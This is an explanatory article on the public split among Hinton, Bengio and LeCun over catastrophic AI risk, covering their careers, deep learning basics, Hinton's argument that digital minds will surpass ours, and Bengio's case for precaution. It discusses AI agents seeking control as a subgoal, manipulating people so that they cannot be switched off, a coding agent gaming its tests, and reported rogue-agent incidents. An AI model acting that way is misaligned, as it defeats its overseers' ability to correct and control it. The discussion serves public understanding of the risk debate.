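# Public disagreement among the founders of deep learning over catastrophic AI risk

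## Who the founders of deep learning are and when they parted

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose research underlies deep learning, the technique behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and were allies for most of their careers. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned that AI could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. LeCun rejects those warnings, as do some other eminent researchers.

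People who want to slow AI development often point to the biologists who organized a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and persuaded others to treat a dangerous technology with restraint. Some also cite the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Churchill and Roosevelt during the Second World War to seek international control of nuclear weapons but failed to persuade them. Governments that look for similar guidance on AI get opposite advice from the scientists with the best claim to have invented it.

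### How deep learning works

A person writes a conventional program as step-by-step instructions. In deep learning, nobody tells the computer how to solve the task, as the Association for Computing Machinery explained when it announced the Turing Award (ACM, 2019). Instead, a learning algorithm finds patterns in many examples that connect an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, to the desired output, such as the label "cat".

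Deep learning trains artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple computing elements called "neurons". These only loosely resemble the neurons in the brain, and they influence one another through weighted connections. Each weight is a number, and changing the weights changes what the network computes. A network with many layers is called "deep".

In a simplified account of training, the network receives a photograph and produces a label. The algorithm measures how wrong the label is, then works backward from the output toward the input to find how much each weight contributed to the error, a calculation called backpropagation. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size.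 After many repetitions, the weights contain what the network has learned. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the resulting behavior, and much of the later argument about safety starts from that fact.

### Three careers

Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field thought neural networks were hopeless. They took as proof a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on perceptrons, an early kind of network. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," Hinton recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a June 2019 profile of the three men in Communications of the ACM. In 1983 he and Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, one of the first networks that could form internal representations in neurons that were not part of the input or output. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and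 Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation lets a network discover such representations for itself, and so solve problems that most researchers had thought it couldn't.

LeCun came across Hinton's work in print while he was a student in France. One of the papers, he says, used coded language to get around the taboo on neural nets. According to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), he met Hinton and Bengio in the 1980s, spent a postdoctoral year in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and then moved to Bell Labs in New Jersey. His best-known contribution is the convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image. A network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can then detect it anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights. In the late 1980s LeCun became the first to train such a network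 on images of handwritten digits. He had also proposed an early version of backpropagation, and his later work with Léon Bottou on building learning systems from interchangeable modules is part of all modern deep learning software.

Bengio earned his degrees at McGill University in Montreal and joined LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. There he combined neural networks with statistical models of sequences, and AT&T and NCR used these ideas in a system that read handwritten checks. His 2000 paper, "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", introduced word embeddings on a large scale. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. What a network learns about "cat" therefore carries over in part to "dog". His group later developed a form of attention, which lets a network learn which parts of a sentence matter most for the word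 it is processing. With Ian Goodfellow he also developed generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Today's language models still depend on embeddings and attention, so Bengio's warnings concern systems based quite directly on his own research.

By the early 2000s the three were among a small group still committed to neural networks. In 2004 Hinton organized a new research community with Canadian government backing, and LeCun and Bengio joined it, according to Business Daily Africa's *Three pioneers in artificial intelligence win Turing Award*. The community was based in a program of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Hinton was the program's founding director, and LeCun and Bengio later directed it together.

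Skeptics at the time reasonably expected training to get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experiments, rather than theorems, showed that bad minima are rare in networks large enough for the task. In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever convinced most people by almost halving the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Hinton credited faster processors and much larger datasets.

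Hinton soon went to Google and LeCun to Facebook, now Meta. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal and built up Mila, which ACM described in 2019 as the largest academic center for deep learning research in the world. He was also advising Microsoft at the time. In May 2015 the three published a review in *Nature* titled "Deep learning", which became one of the field's standard references.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had each by then held out for years against most of their profession and won. Drawing on that experience, Hinton advised young researchers to follow their intuitions even when told they are wrong, because if their intuitions are bad, it does not matter what they do. After that history, all three are unlikely to give up a view because they are outnumbered.

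### The prizes and the "godfathers"

ACM announced the Turing Award on 27 March 2019. The award carried $1 million, with financial support from Google. ACM cited conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". In 2024 Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, a physicist who had worked on neural networks in the 1980s. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton* lists the Boltzmann machine, which uses mathematics from statistical physics, among the inventions behind that prize.

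All three men then shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* lists seven winners: Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield, LeCun, Jensen Huang, Bill Dally and Fei-Fei Li. QEPrize's *His Majesty The King presents 2024 and 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prizes* credits Hopfield and the three Turing laureates with developing and championing neural networks, Huang and Dally of the chip company Nvidia with advancing the hardware, and Li with leading the creation of the datasets.

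These honors explain why ministers and journalists listen to the three. The juries rewarded their inventions and did not assess forecasts about what those inventions would do to society, including whether they could cause human extinction.

The label "godfathers of AI" comes from the press. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* put it in quotation marks and added "so-called", though the University of Toronto now uses it on its own page about Hinton. BBC's *AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li says she is 'proud to be different'* adapts the label for Li, the only woman among the seven prizewinners of 2025. The label leaves out other people who could be called founders. One is the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published the long short-term memory network with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. Speech recognition and translation systems relied on that design for years. Schmidhuber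 has long argued that the three laureates received credit that belongs to earlier researchers, himself included. Rumelhart, Williams and Sejnowski also co-invented the work for which ACM honored Hinton. "Founders of deep learning" is likewise shorthand and should not suggest that three people created the field alone.

### What they agreed on in public before 2023

In January 2015 all three signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. LeCun signed as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and other prominent signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the three co-founders of DeepMind and Jensen Huang. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the earliest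 writers to argue that advanced AI could end human life, also signed.

Such a broad group could sign because the text was mild. The signatories wrote that AI's potential benefits were huge, that avoiding "potential pitfalls" was important, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They recommended more research toward that end, but did not mention extinction or propose that anyone slow down. LeCun could therefore sign it in 2015 and reject calls for a pause in 2023 without contradicting himself.

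The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) went further. They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, a site made famous by a 1975 meeting of biologists. The organizers drew up candidate principles from existing reports and kept 23, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" that are "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth. Under principle 5, development teams should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

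LeCun signed the principles, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The Future of Life Institute's program shows that he also gave a talk at the conference and sat with Bengio and Schmidhuber on its panel about human-level AI. Hinton was not on that panel, and his support for the principles is harder to establish, so the 2015 letter is safer evidence of a position all three shared. Principle 21 was also worded loosely enough that people who disagreed about the risk could endorse it. It
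 calls for effort "commensurate" with the expected impact, which could mean almost nothing to someone who thinks that impact is close to zero, or emergency measures to someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten.

Two years later there was still little sign of a quarrel. In the 2019 profile LeCun called machines "very, very stupid" and said the smartest of them had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio thought human-level AI "might take a very long time". Hinton worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons, and LeCun about governments that track their citizens and companies that ignore bias in their algorithms. Bengio had helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, the previous December. The dangers they raised in the profile all came from people using AI badly, and none of the three mentioned a system that would act against its makers.

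### The terms of the dispute

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own actions. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using AI to design a pandemic virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For instance, if a system had copied itself onto computers in many countries, its operators could not stop it by switching off their own machines. Someone can take the danger of misuse seriously and dismiss loss of control, or the reverse.

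Most of the argument since 2023 has been about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, not only by answering. For example, an agent can repair a faulty program by opening the files, rewriting the code, running the tests and trying again if they fail. Many current agents have an LLM at their core.

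Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, if engineers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes the tests, it may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the bug.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its learned numerical values so that anyone can run and modify it. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023, when LeCun was its chief AI scientist. A company cannot take the weights back after publishing them, because other people will already have copies.

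### Timeline of the split

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed.
- 1 May 2023: Hinton's resignation from Google became public.
- 30 May 2023: Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. LeCun did not sign, as DW reported.
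- October 2024: Hinton and Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
- 22 October 2025: Hinton and Bengio backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The date is that of SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025); the institute's own site gives 22 September.
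- 5 November 2025: King Charles III presented the Queen Elizabeth Prize to all three men at St James's Palace.
- November 2025: LeCun announced that he would leave Meta to found a company.
- 2026: The Future of Life Institute counted more than 134,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement.

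## Geoffrey Hinton: why he expects digital minds to surpass ours

Hinton long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. In early 2023 he decided he had been wrong, and by May he had left Google and begun to warn the public. He argues that digital systems can learn far more than people because identical copies can pool what they learn. His second argument, which does not follow from the first, is that a system much more intelligent than people would tend to seek control and would probably get it.

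### Why he left Google

Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The New York Times published the news on 1 May. He gave his age, 75, as part of the reason. The other reason, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

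Some coverage suggested that Hinton had left Google so he could criticize it. He denied this on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly.

He also told the Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, quotes him saying of AI that it is hard to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things", and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports, however, that in January 2026 he told the BBC program Newsnight he was very sad about where the technology had gone but did not regret his part in it, because "it would have been developed without me".

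Hinton told MIT Technology Review in May 2023, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought the models were already very close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it. He had once expected this to take up to 50 years and now tentatively said 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture*, an account of his February 2024 talk there, puts his earlier estimate at up to a century. He told The Spectator (*'We may be history'*, 2023) that he had not been able to sleep for months, and that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed "because they speak very good English".

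Hinton had been impressed that GPT-4 was starting to show common-sense reasoning, and that models like it seemed to know about a thousand times as much as any one person despite having far fewer connections. He estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models about one trillion. On those figures, a model holds about 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The thousandfold figure is only an impression, because there is no unit for measuring knowledge, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than 100,000 for the brain to hold more per connection.

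### Mortal computation

Hinton's explanation for digital minds' advantage starts with hardware. The abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts two kinds of computer that learn.

Manufacturers build digital chips so that the same program gives the same result on any of them. This consistency requires very precise fabrication and a lot of energy, but it makes the program separate from the machine. Anyone with a trained network's weights can run the same network on other hardware. Hinton calls such a network immortal because a copy can keep running after the original machine is destroyed.

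The alternative is to use cheap, imprecise analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digits. No two analog devices behave in quite the same way. A learning procedure could still find weights that suit the quirks of one device, and that device would need very little power. But those weights would be useless in another device, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. He thinks brains work this way, since one person's connection strengths suit that person's neurons and would be useless in someone else's brain.

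A mortal computer can still transfer its knowledge if a younger one learns to imitate its outputs. Pupils learn from teachers this way, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

Hinton had worked on the analog approach himself. In December 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, a learning procedure that could run on analog hardware. On 25 May 2023 he gave a public lecture at Cambridge on mortal computation, announced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) as "Two Paths to Intelligence". He nevertheless concluded that backpropagation, which needs digital precision, scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

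### What copies can share

Suppose an engineer makes two copies of a network and gives one of them legal texts and the other chemistry papers. Some weight starts at 0.500 in both. After reading its batch, the first copy computes that this weight should go up by 0.004, and the second that it should go down by 0.002. The engineer averages the two changes, which gives +0.001, and sets the weight to 0.501 in both copies. The same happens to every other weight, and both copies now carry some of what each has learned. With N copies the rule is

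w ← w + (1/N) · (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N),

where Δwᵢ is the change that copy i computed from its own data. In ordinary training each Δwᵢ equals −η·∂Lᵢ/∂w, with Lᵢ the error on that copy's data. The average is then exactly the step that a single network would take to reduce the average error over all N sets of data. A thousand copies can therefore take in a thousand batches in roughly the time that one copy needs for one batch, plus the time it takes to exchange the results.

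In a BBC interview reported by Taylor (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a transcript of a conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average, while a sentence carries about 100 bits.

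Dividing a trillion by 100 gives ten billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds and never slept would need almost 1,600 years to say them all. Hinton estimates a human life at about two billion seconds, so matching one exchange between copies would take 25 lifetimes of continuous talk.

The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- Each connection contributes about one useful bit. Engineers usually store a weight in more bits than that, but many of the bits in an update are redundant or noise.
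- A bit in a weight is worth as much as a bit in a sentence. This is doubtful, because a sentence draws on everything that the listener already knows. Someone who hears "the bridge is closed" can rearrange a whole day's plans around four words.
- The copies are identical in design and stay close to one another. If they train separately for a long time, their weights drift apart and a simple average may work badly.
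- The copies are still learning. The copies of GPT-4 that answered users in 2023 did not change their weights as they did so, and when Hinton said that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", he was describing training.

The gap remains wide even after a large discount for this. If only one bit in a thousand is useful, a single exchange still carries as much information as ten million sentences, or about a year and a half of uninterrupted speech. Copies also average their changes many thousands of times during training.

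Hinton's comparison of chatbots with individual people is more open to doubt. He claims that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, but people also pool knowledge, slowly, through books, schools and the division of labor. No single person understands everything that goes into an airliner. A system that knows more than any individual may still know less than a civilization does. Hinton also moves quickly from knowledge to intelligence, which is a different thing. The abstract says that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

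### Whether the models understand, and how much data they need

Pooling helps little if the copies have no real knowledge to share. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they repeat likely strings of words without understanding them. Hinton answered this criticism in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. He says a program can predict words passably from a table of common phrases, guessing "chips" after "fish and", for example. But when the next word begins the answer to a question, he argues, a system that has not understood the question will usually guess wrong. He concludes that training a network to predict really well forces it to understand.

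The argument shows that understanding would help a network predict, and that very good prediction is hard to explain without some understanding. It doesn't show how deep that understanding goes, or whether a network can learn from text alone what people learn from living in the physical world.

The best-known objection to Hinton's comparison is that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a language model needs. Hinton grants this. He told Mounk that the brain has about a hundred trillion connections and only a few billion experiences to learn from, while the largest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples. By his numbers, a brain has some 50,000 connections for every second of life, while a model has at most about one for every example. He concludes that the two solve different problems. Backpropagation is good at fitting a lot of experience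 into few connections, while the brain is good at learning a lot from little experience, perhaps with a different algorithm nobody has yet identified.

That concession matters because it means machines are better at learning in some senses but not in others. Hinton offers two replies. In 2023 he pointed out that a trained model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples. He said in AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* that the human advantage disappears when a person's speed is compared with that. The reply is partly fair, because although the trained model draws on trillions of earlier examples, an adult also draws on a childhood and on whatever evolution built in.

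His other reply concerns where new data will come from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, never ran short of data because it played against itself. One network judged positions and another suggested moves. The program then looked ahead through many lines of play and corrected both networks wherever the results contradicted them. Hinton expects language models to improve in a similar way, by reasoning from their beliefs and revising those that turn out to be inconsistent, and he thinks they already do some of this. He says the method works very well in "closed worlds" such as chess and mathematics, where a program can check its own answers. But it has no comparable way to check whether its plan for a hospital or an election would have worked.

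### From more intelligence to a loss of control

Hinton accepts that learning faster does not make a machine want to rule anyone. In the MIT abstract, he even suggests that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war than people are, because they did not evolve. He warns there, however, that if a digital superintelligence "ever wanted to take control", people probably could not stop it.

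Hinton thinks an AI agent would seek control because control would help it reach almost any goal. Getting more money or computing power would also help, as would making sure that nobody switches the agent off before it has finished. Writers on AI safety call these steps instrumental subgoals. In May 2023 Hinton pointed to early experiments such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which linked chatbots to other programs so that they could string simple tasks together. He told the MIT Technology Review conference that such a system would very quickly realize that "getting more control is a very good subgoal".

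An agent can seek control without malice or a survival instinct, but it must care about some outcome in the world, be able to plan far ahead, and have more to gain from extra control than from simply doing its job. An agent with ten minutes to repair a faulty program gains almost nothing by taking over a power grid, whereas one whose owners tell it to maximize profits for ten years could use almost any extra resource. The danger therefore depends heavily on the goals companies set and how long they let agents run. Engineers can also train agents not to grab resources, but Hinton doubts that such guardrails would hold against something cleverer than their designers. "Smart things can outsmart us," he said. In October 2026 he cited that summer's incidents as a sign that rogue agents were no longer science fiction.

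He then argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that people would be like three-year-olds beside advanced AI (covered by ZME Science). The only counterexample he could think of was a baby's control over its mother, which he later developed into a proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts. In a 2025 CBS interview (covered by Fortune), he compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub that will grow up.

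These comparisons are weaker than the argument about subgoals. Politicians give orders to scientists who could easily outthink them, and boards dismiss brilliant executives. Such control depends on law and on everyone involved being human and of broadly similar ability, so it may not extend to a much larger gap in ability. The tiger comparison has another weakness, which is that a tiger's instincts come from evolution, whereas an AI system's tendencies come from training that people at least partly choose. Hinton himself relied on that difference in September 2026, when he said that designers must work out how to build AI that "won't want to" get rid of people.

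Hinton argues that people could not simply turn the machine off, because it could persuade them not to. He told the 2023 conference that models learn how to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli, and that a system that can't pull a lever can get a person to pull it. With enough skill in manipulation, he said, "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he applied this argument to the off switch that October, and in January 2026 he told Newsnight that "the idea that you could just turn it off won't work". Operators could limit whom a system talks to, but companies make money by letting millions of people talk to their models. Hinton's claim also concerns systems far more persuasive than any person, and nobody has yet been able to test such systems.

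### His estimates, 2023 to 2026

Hinton has given these answers about how likely the worst outcomes are:

- March 2023: CBS asked him to put a number on the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He laughed, said that it lay between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added that it was "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange.
- December 2024: BBC Radio 4 asked about a possible AI apocalypse, and he said "10% to 20%".
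- 2025: he told CBS that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking control from people. He called this a "wild guess". He also said that the true figure was very likely above 1 percent and below 99 percent, and that nearly all experts could agree on that much.
- 9 September 2026: Victoria Derbyshire of Newsnight asked whether there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The day before, Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Hinton replied that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent.
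- November 2026: he told the Guardian that he was not a "doomer", but also that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", a remark that became the headline of TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*.

Hinton gave these estimates in response to different questions, so they don't show a single estimate changing over time. AI could take control without killing everyone, and a risk within ten years is smaller than the same risk with no deadline. Derbyshire suggested the 10 percent figure in September 2026, and Hinton accepted it. The 10 to 20 percent estimate already includes a reduction that he makes because respected colleagues disagree with him.

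His estimate of how much time is left has changed much more clearly. In the Newsnight interview, he said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Hinton's reply, which he gave in a Guardian interview on 13 October. Hinton said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific.

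Huang is right that the 10 percent figure doesn't come from data or a tested model, and Hinton has never claimed otherwise. The bus example still works if the true figure is 3 percent or even 1 percent, since few people would board that bus either, but it fails if the figure is one in a million. Hinton's position is weaker here than he makes it sound. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, he also needs an argument for calling 1 percent foolish. His argument is that people have never made anything more intelligent than themselves, so they have no record of safety to rely on. That is a good reason not to assume the risk is tiny, but it isn't a reason to prefer an estimate of 10 percent to one of 1 percent.

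### What he wants done

In May 2023 Hinton told the MIT Technology Review conference that he had no remedy for the danger he saw: "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't." PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* reports that he told the Times companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Yet he had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Brown reports that he thought stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. In his view, Google could not hold back while Microsoft went ahead, the United States and China were in the same position, and the technology was too promising in fields like medicine for people to give it up.

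The one ground Hinton saw for cooperation was that every country would lose if AI took over, so even rivals should be able to work together to prevent it. Misuse gives rivals less reason to cooperate, because a government may well want a better cyberweapon than its neighbor has. Hinton's hope for international agreement therefore depends on leaders believing in the danger that his critics find least credible.

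Since then Hinton has asked for more. In January 2026 he called for research into whether people can coexist with more intelligent machines, and compared the moment to the early days of nuclear and chemical weapons, when international agreements became necessary. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record each failure. He had called a pause naive, but he came close to asking for one in a CNN segment. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he said it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understood how to live with them.

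Hinton was most specific about regulation in an interview that the Guardian published on 3 November 2026, ahead of a documentary about him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, a company would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it did more good than harm. He said that releasing first and suing later had failed with thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and accused the technology companies of wanting the same treatment for AI. He also backed a plan from Finland's president, which 32 other countries have taken up, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. It would require testing, independent evaluation and common standards for the most advanced models, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól*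 (2026).

The comparison with drugs suits some of the harms that worry Hinton better than others. A trial can show how often a medicine injures patients, because thousands of people take it and the injuries are visible. No such trial can measure the chance of an event that would happen only once and could not be undone. Approval before release also comes too late if a system gets out of control while its makers are still training or testing it. A regulator would need powers over the laboratory as well as the product to deal with that.

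Hinton does not expect most leaders to act until something goes badly wrong. He told the Guardian that the summer's attack on the website Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was AI's Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, and that a "Chernobyl" could follow this year or next. He meant something like a vast power cut, or a hack that brings down the payment system for a week. He said the world would recover and its leaders would finally come to their senses, "except Trump", according to the Hungarian news site 444. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but cared more about the money. He added that he felt a duty to use up his professional reputation completely in warning people.

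## Yoshua Bengio: why uncertainty calls for caution

Bengio is as alarmed as Hinton, but he assumes less. Hinton tries to show that digital minds will surpass ours and would probably take control. Bengio argues that nobody can rule this out and nobody knows how to prevent it, so people should take precautions before they build such systems. He has also founded a research organization, LawZero, to develop a kind of AI that he believes would be safe.

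### How he changed his mind

Well before 2023, Bengio knew the argument that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He had read it in a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had followed the reasoning but had not taken in what it meant for his own career.

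At the time, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, which made it easy to put off thinking about the danger. He assumed society would enjoy the benefits of weaker systems long before then. He also expected human-level systems to work so differently from existing ones that nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for them. His own research aimed to give neural networks "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, and he was content to leave safety to other people.

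When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it performed. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the computing power, the data and the length of training. Bengio and several other researchers had written papers arguing that deep learning still lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that he saw as a possible way to close that gap.

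In 2023, Bengio cut his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90 percent confidence. That range is narrow, given that he says nobody can model the question. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he allowed that progress might stall and that human-level AI could take decades.

In March 2023 Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. He worried about misuse as much as loss of control. Anyone could retrain a harmless-looking model for a malicious purpose at almost no cost, he wrote, and AutoGPT had shown how easily a chatbot could be turned into an agent. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable.

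Bengio says that before 2023 he had been "looking the other way". People want to believe their work does good, and he found it painful to consider that his might contribute to something terrible. He thinks similar feelings may partly explain why his colleagues disagree about the danger. He writes that he cannot dismiss the possibility of catastrophe when he thinks of his grandson, then 20 months old. His account explains how an expert could overlook a real danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. Both fear and pride can distort judgment, and Bengio says he is probably still biased.

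### The argument for precaution

Bengio's case has four premises:

1. Human-level AI may arrive within years.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend.
3. If it went wrong, the harm could be irreversible.
4. Anyone who has to make a decision and cannot rule out harm of that kind should take precautions.

Bengio concludes that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, and that until they can, slowing down may be worth the drawbacks.

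The second premise is the hardest to attack. Bengio calls it indisputable and says that people who tell him not to worry can't offer a method for controlling even the general-purpose systems of 2024. But the premise describes only what people know now, so a critic can accept it and reply that engineers will learn to control these systems as they build them, as they did with aircraft. Bengio agrees that a method may exist and wants a huge effort to find it, but he doubts that people would get many chances to learn from their mistakes with a system more intelligent than they are.

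The third premise depends on how an AI system might come to threaten everyone. Bengio shares Hinton's argument about instrumental subgoals, but he thinks there is a simpler possibility, that somebody gives a system the goal of preserving itself. He says a few people would welcome rule by machines, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a theory about what goals machines tend to develop, but it makes the large assumption that such people could get hold of a system powerful enough to defeat everyone else's.

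Bengio illustrates the fourth premise with a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio concludes that scientists should not make claims they can't support, but that decision-makers often have to act before the evidence is complete. Assuming that every 10 percent possibility will happen means being wrong nine times out of ten, so Szilard's rule makes sense only where missing the tenth case would do more harm than the nine false alarms together.

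That condition can be written as simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the probability that a precaution removes, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C.

If L is eight billion lives, p is 5 percent, and the precaution removes a tenth of p, the expected saving is 40 million lives. If p is one in a million, the same precaution saves 800 lives on average, and a delay in useful medicines could easily cause more deaths than that. Because caution can do harm, "we can't rule it out" is not enough to settle what to do, and Bengio's argument also requires p to be well above zero.

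Bengio's argument also requires r to be well above zero, but he develops this part less. A pause in one country might remove almost none of the risk if other countries carried on. Bengio recognizes this difficulty, and writes that if every country could coordinate perfectly, they could refrain from dangerous experiments and would not need a technical solution. He fears that governments will worry more about a rival's supremacy than about rogue machines, because they have centuries of experience with war and none with such machines. He proposes treaties backed by controls built into advanced chips, which would run only code that both sides had approved. He concedes that this could fail if someone found a way to train powerful systems with far less computing power.

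On C, Bengio tells people who want to speed up AI development that humanity could accept finding a cure for cancer "a bit later". That is a reasonable trade for humanity if the risk of catastrophe is a few percent, but a much worse one for patients who would die in the meantime. A full defense of delay would have to account for their deaths.

### His replies to the main objections

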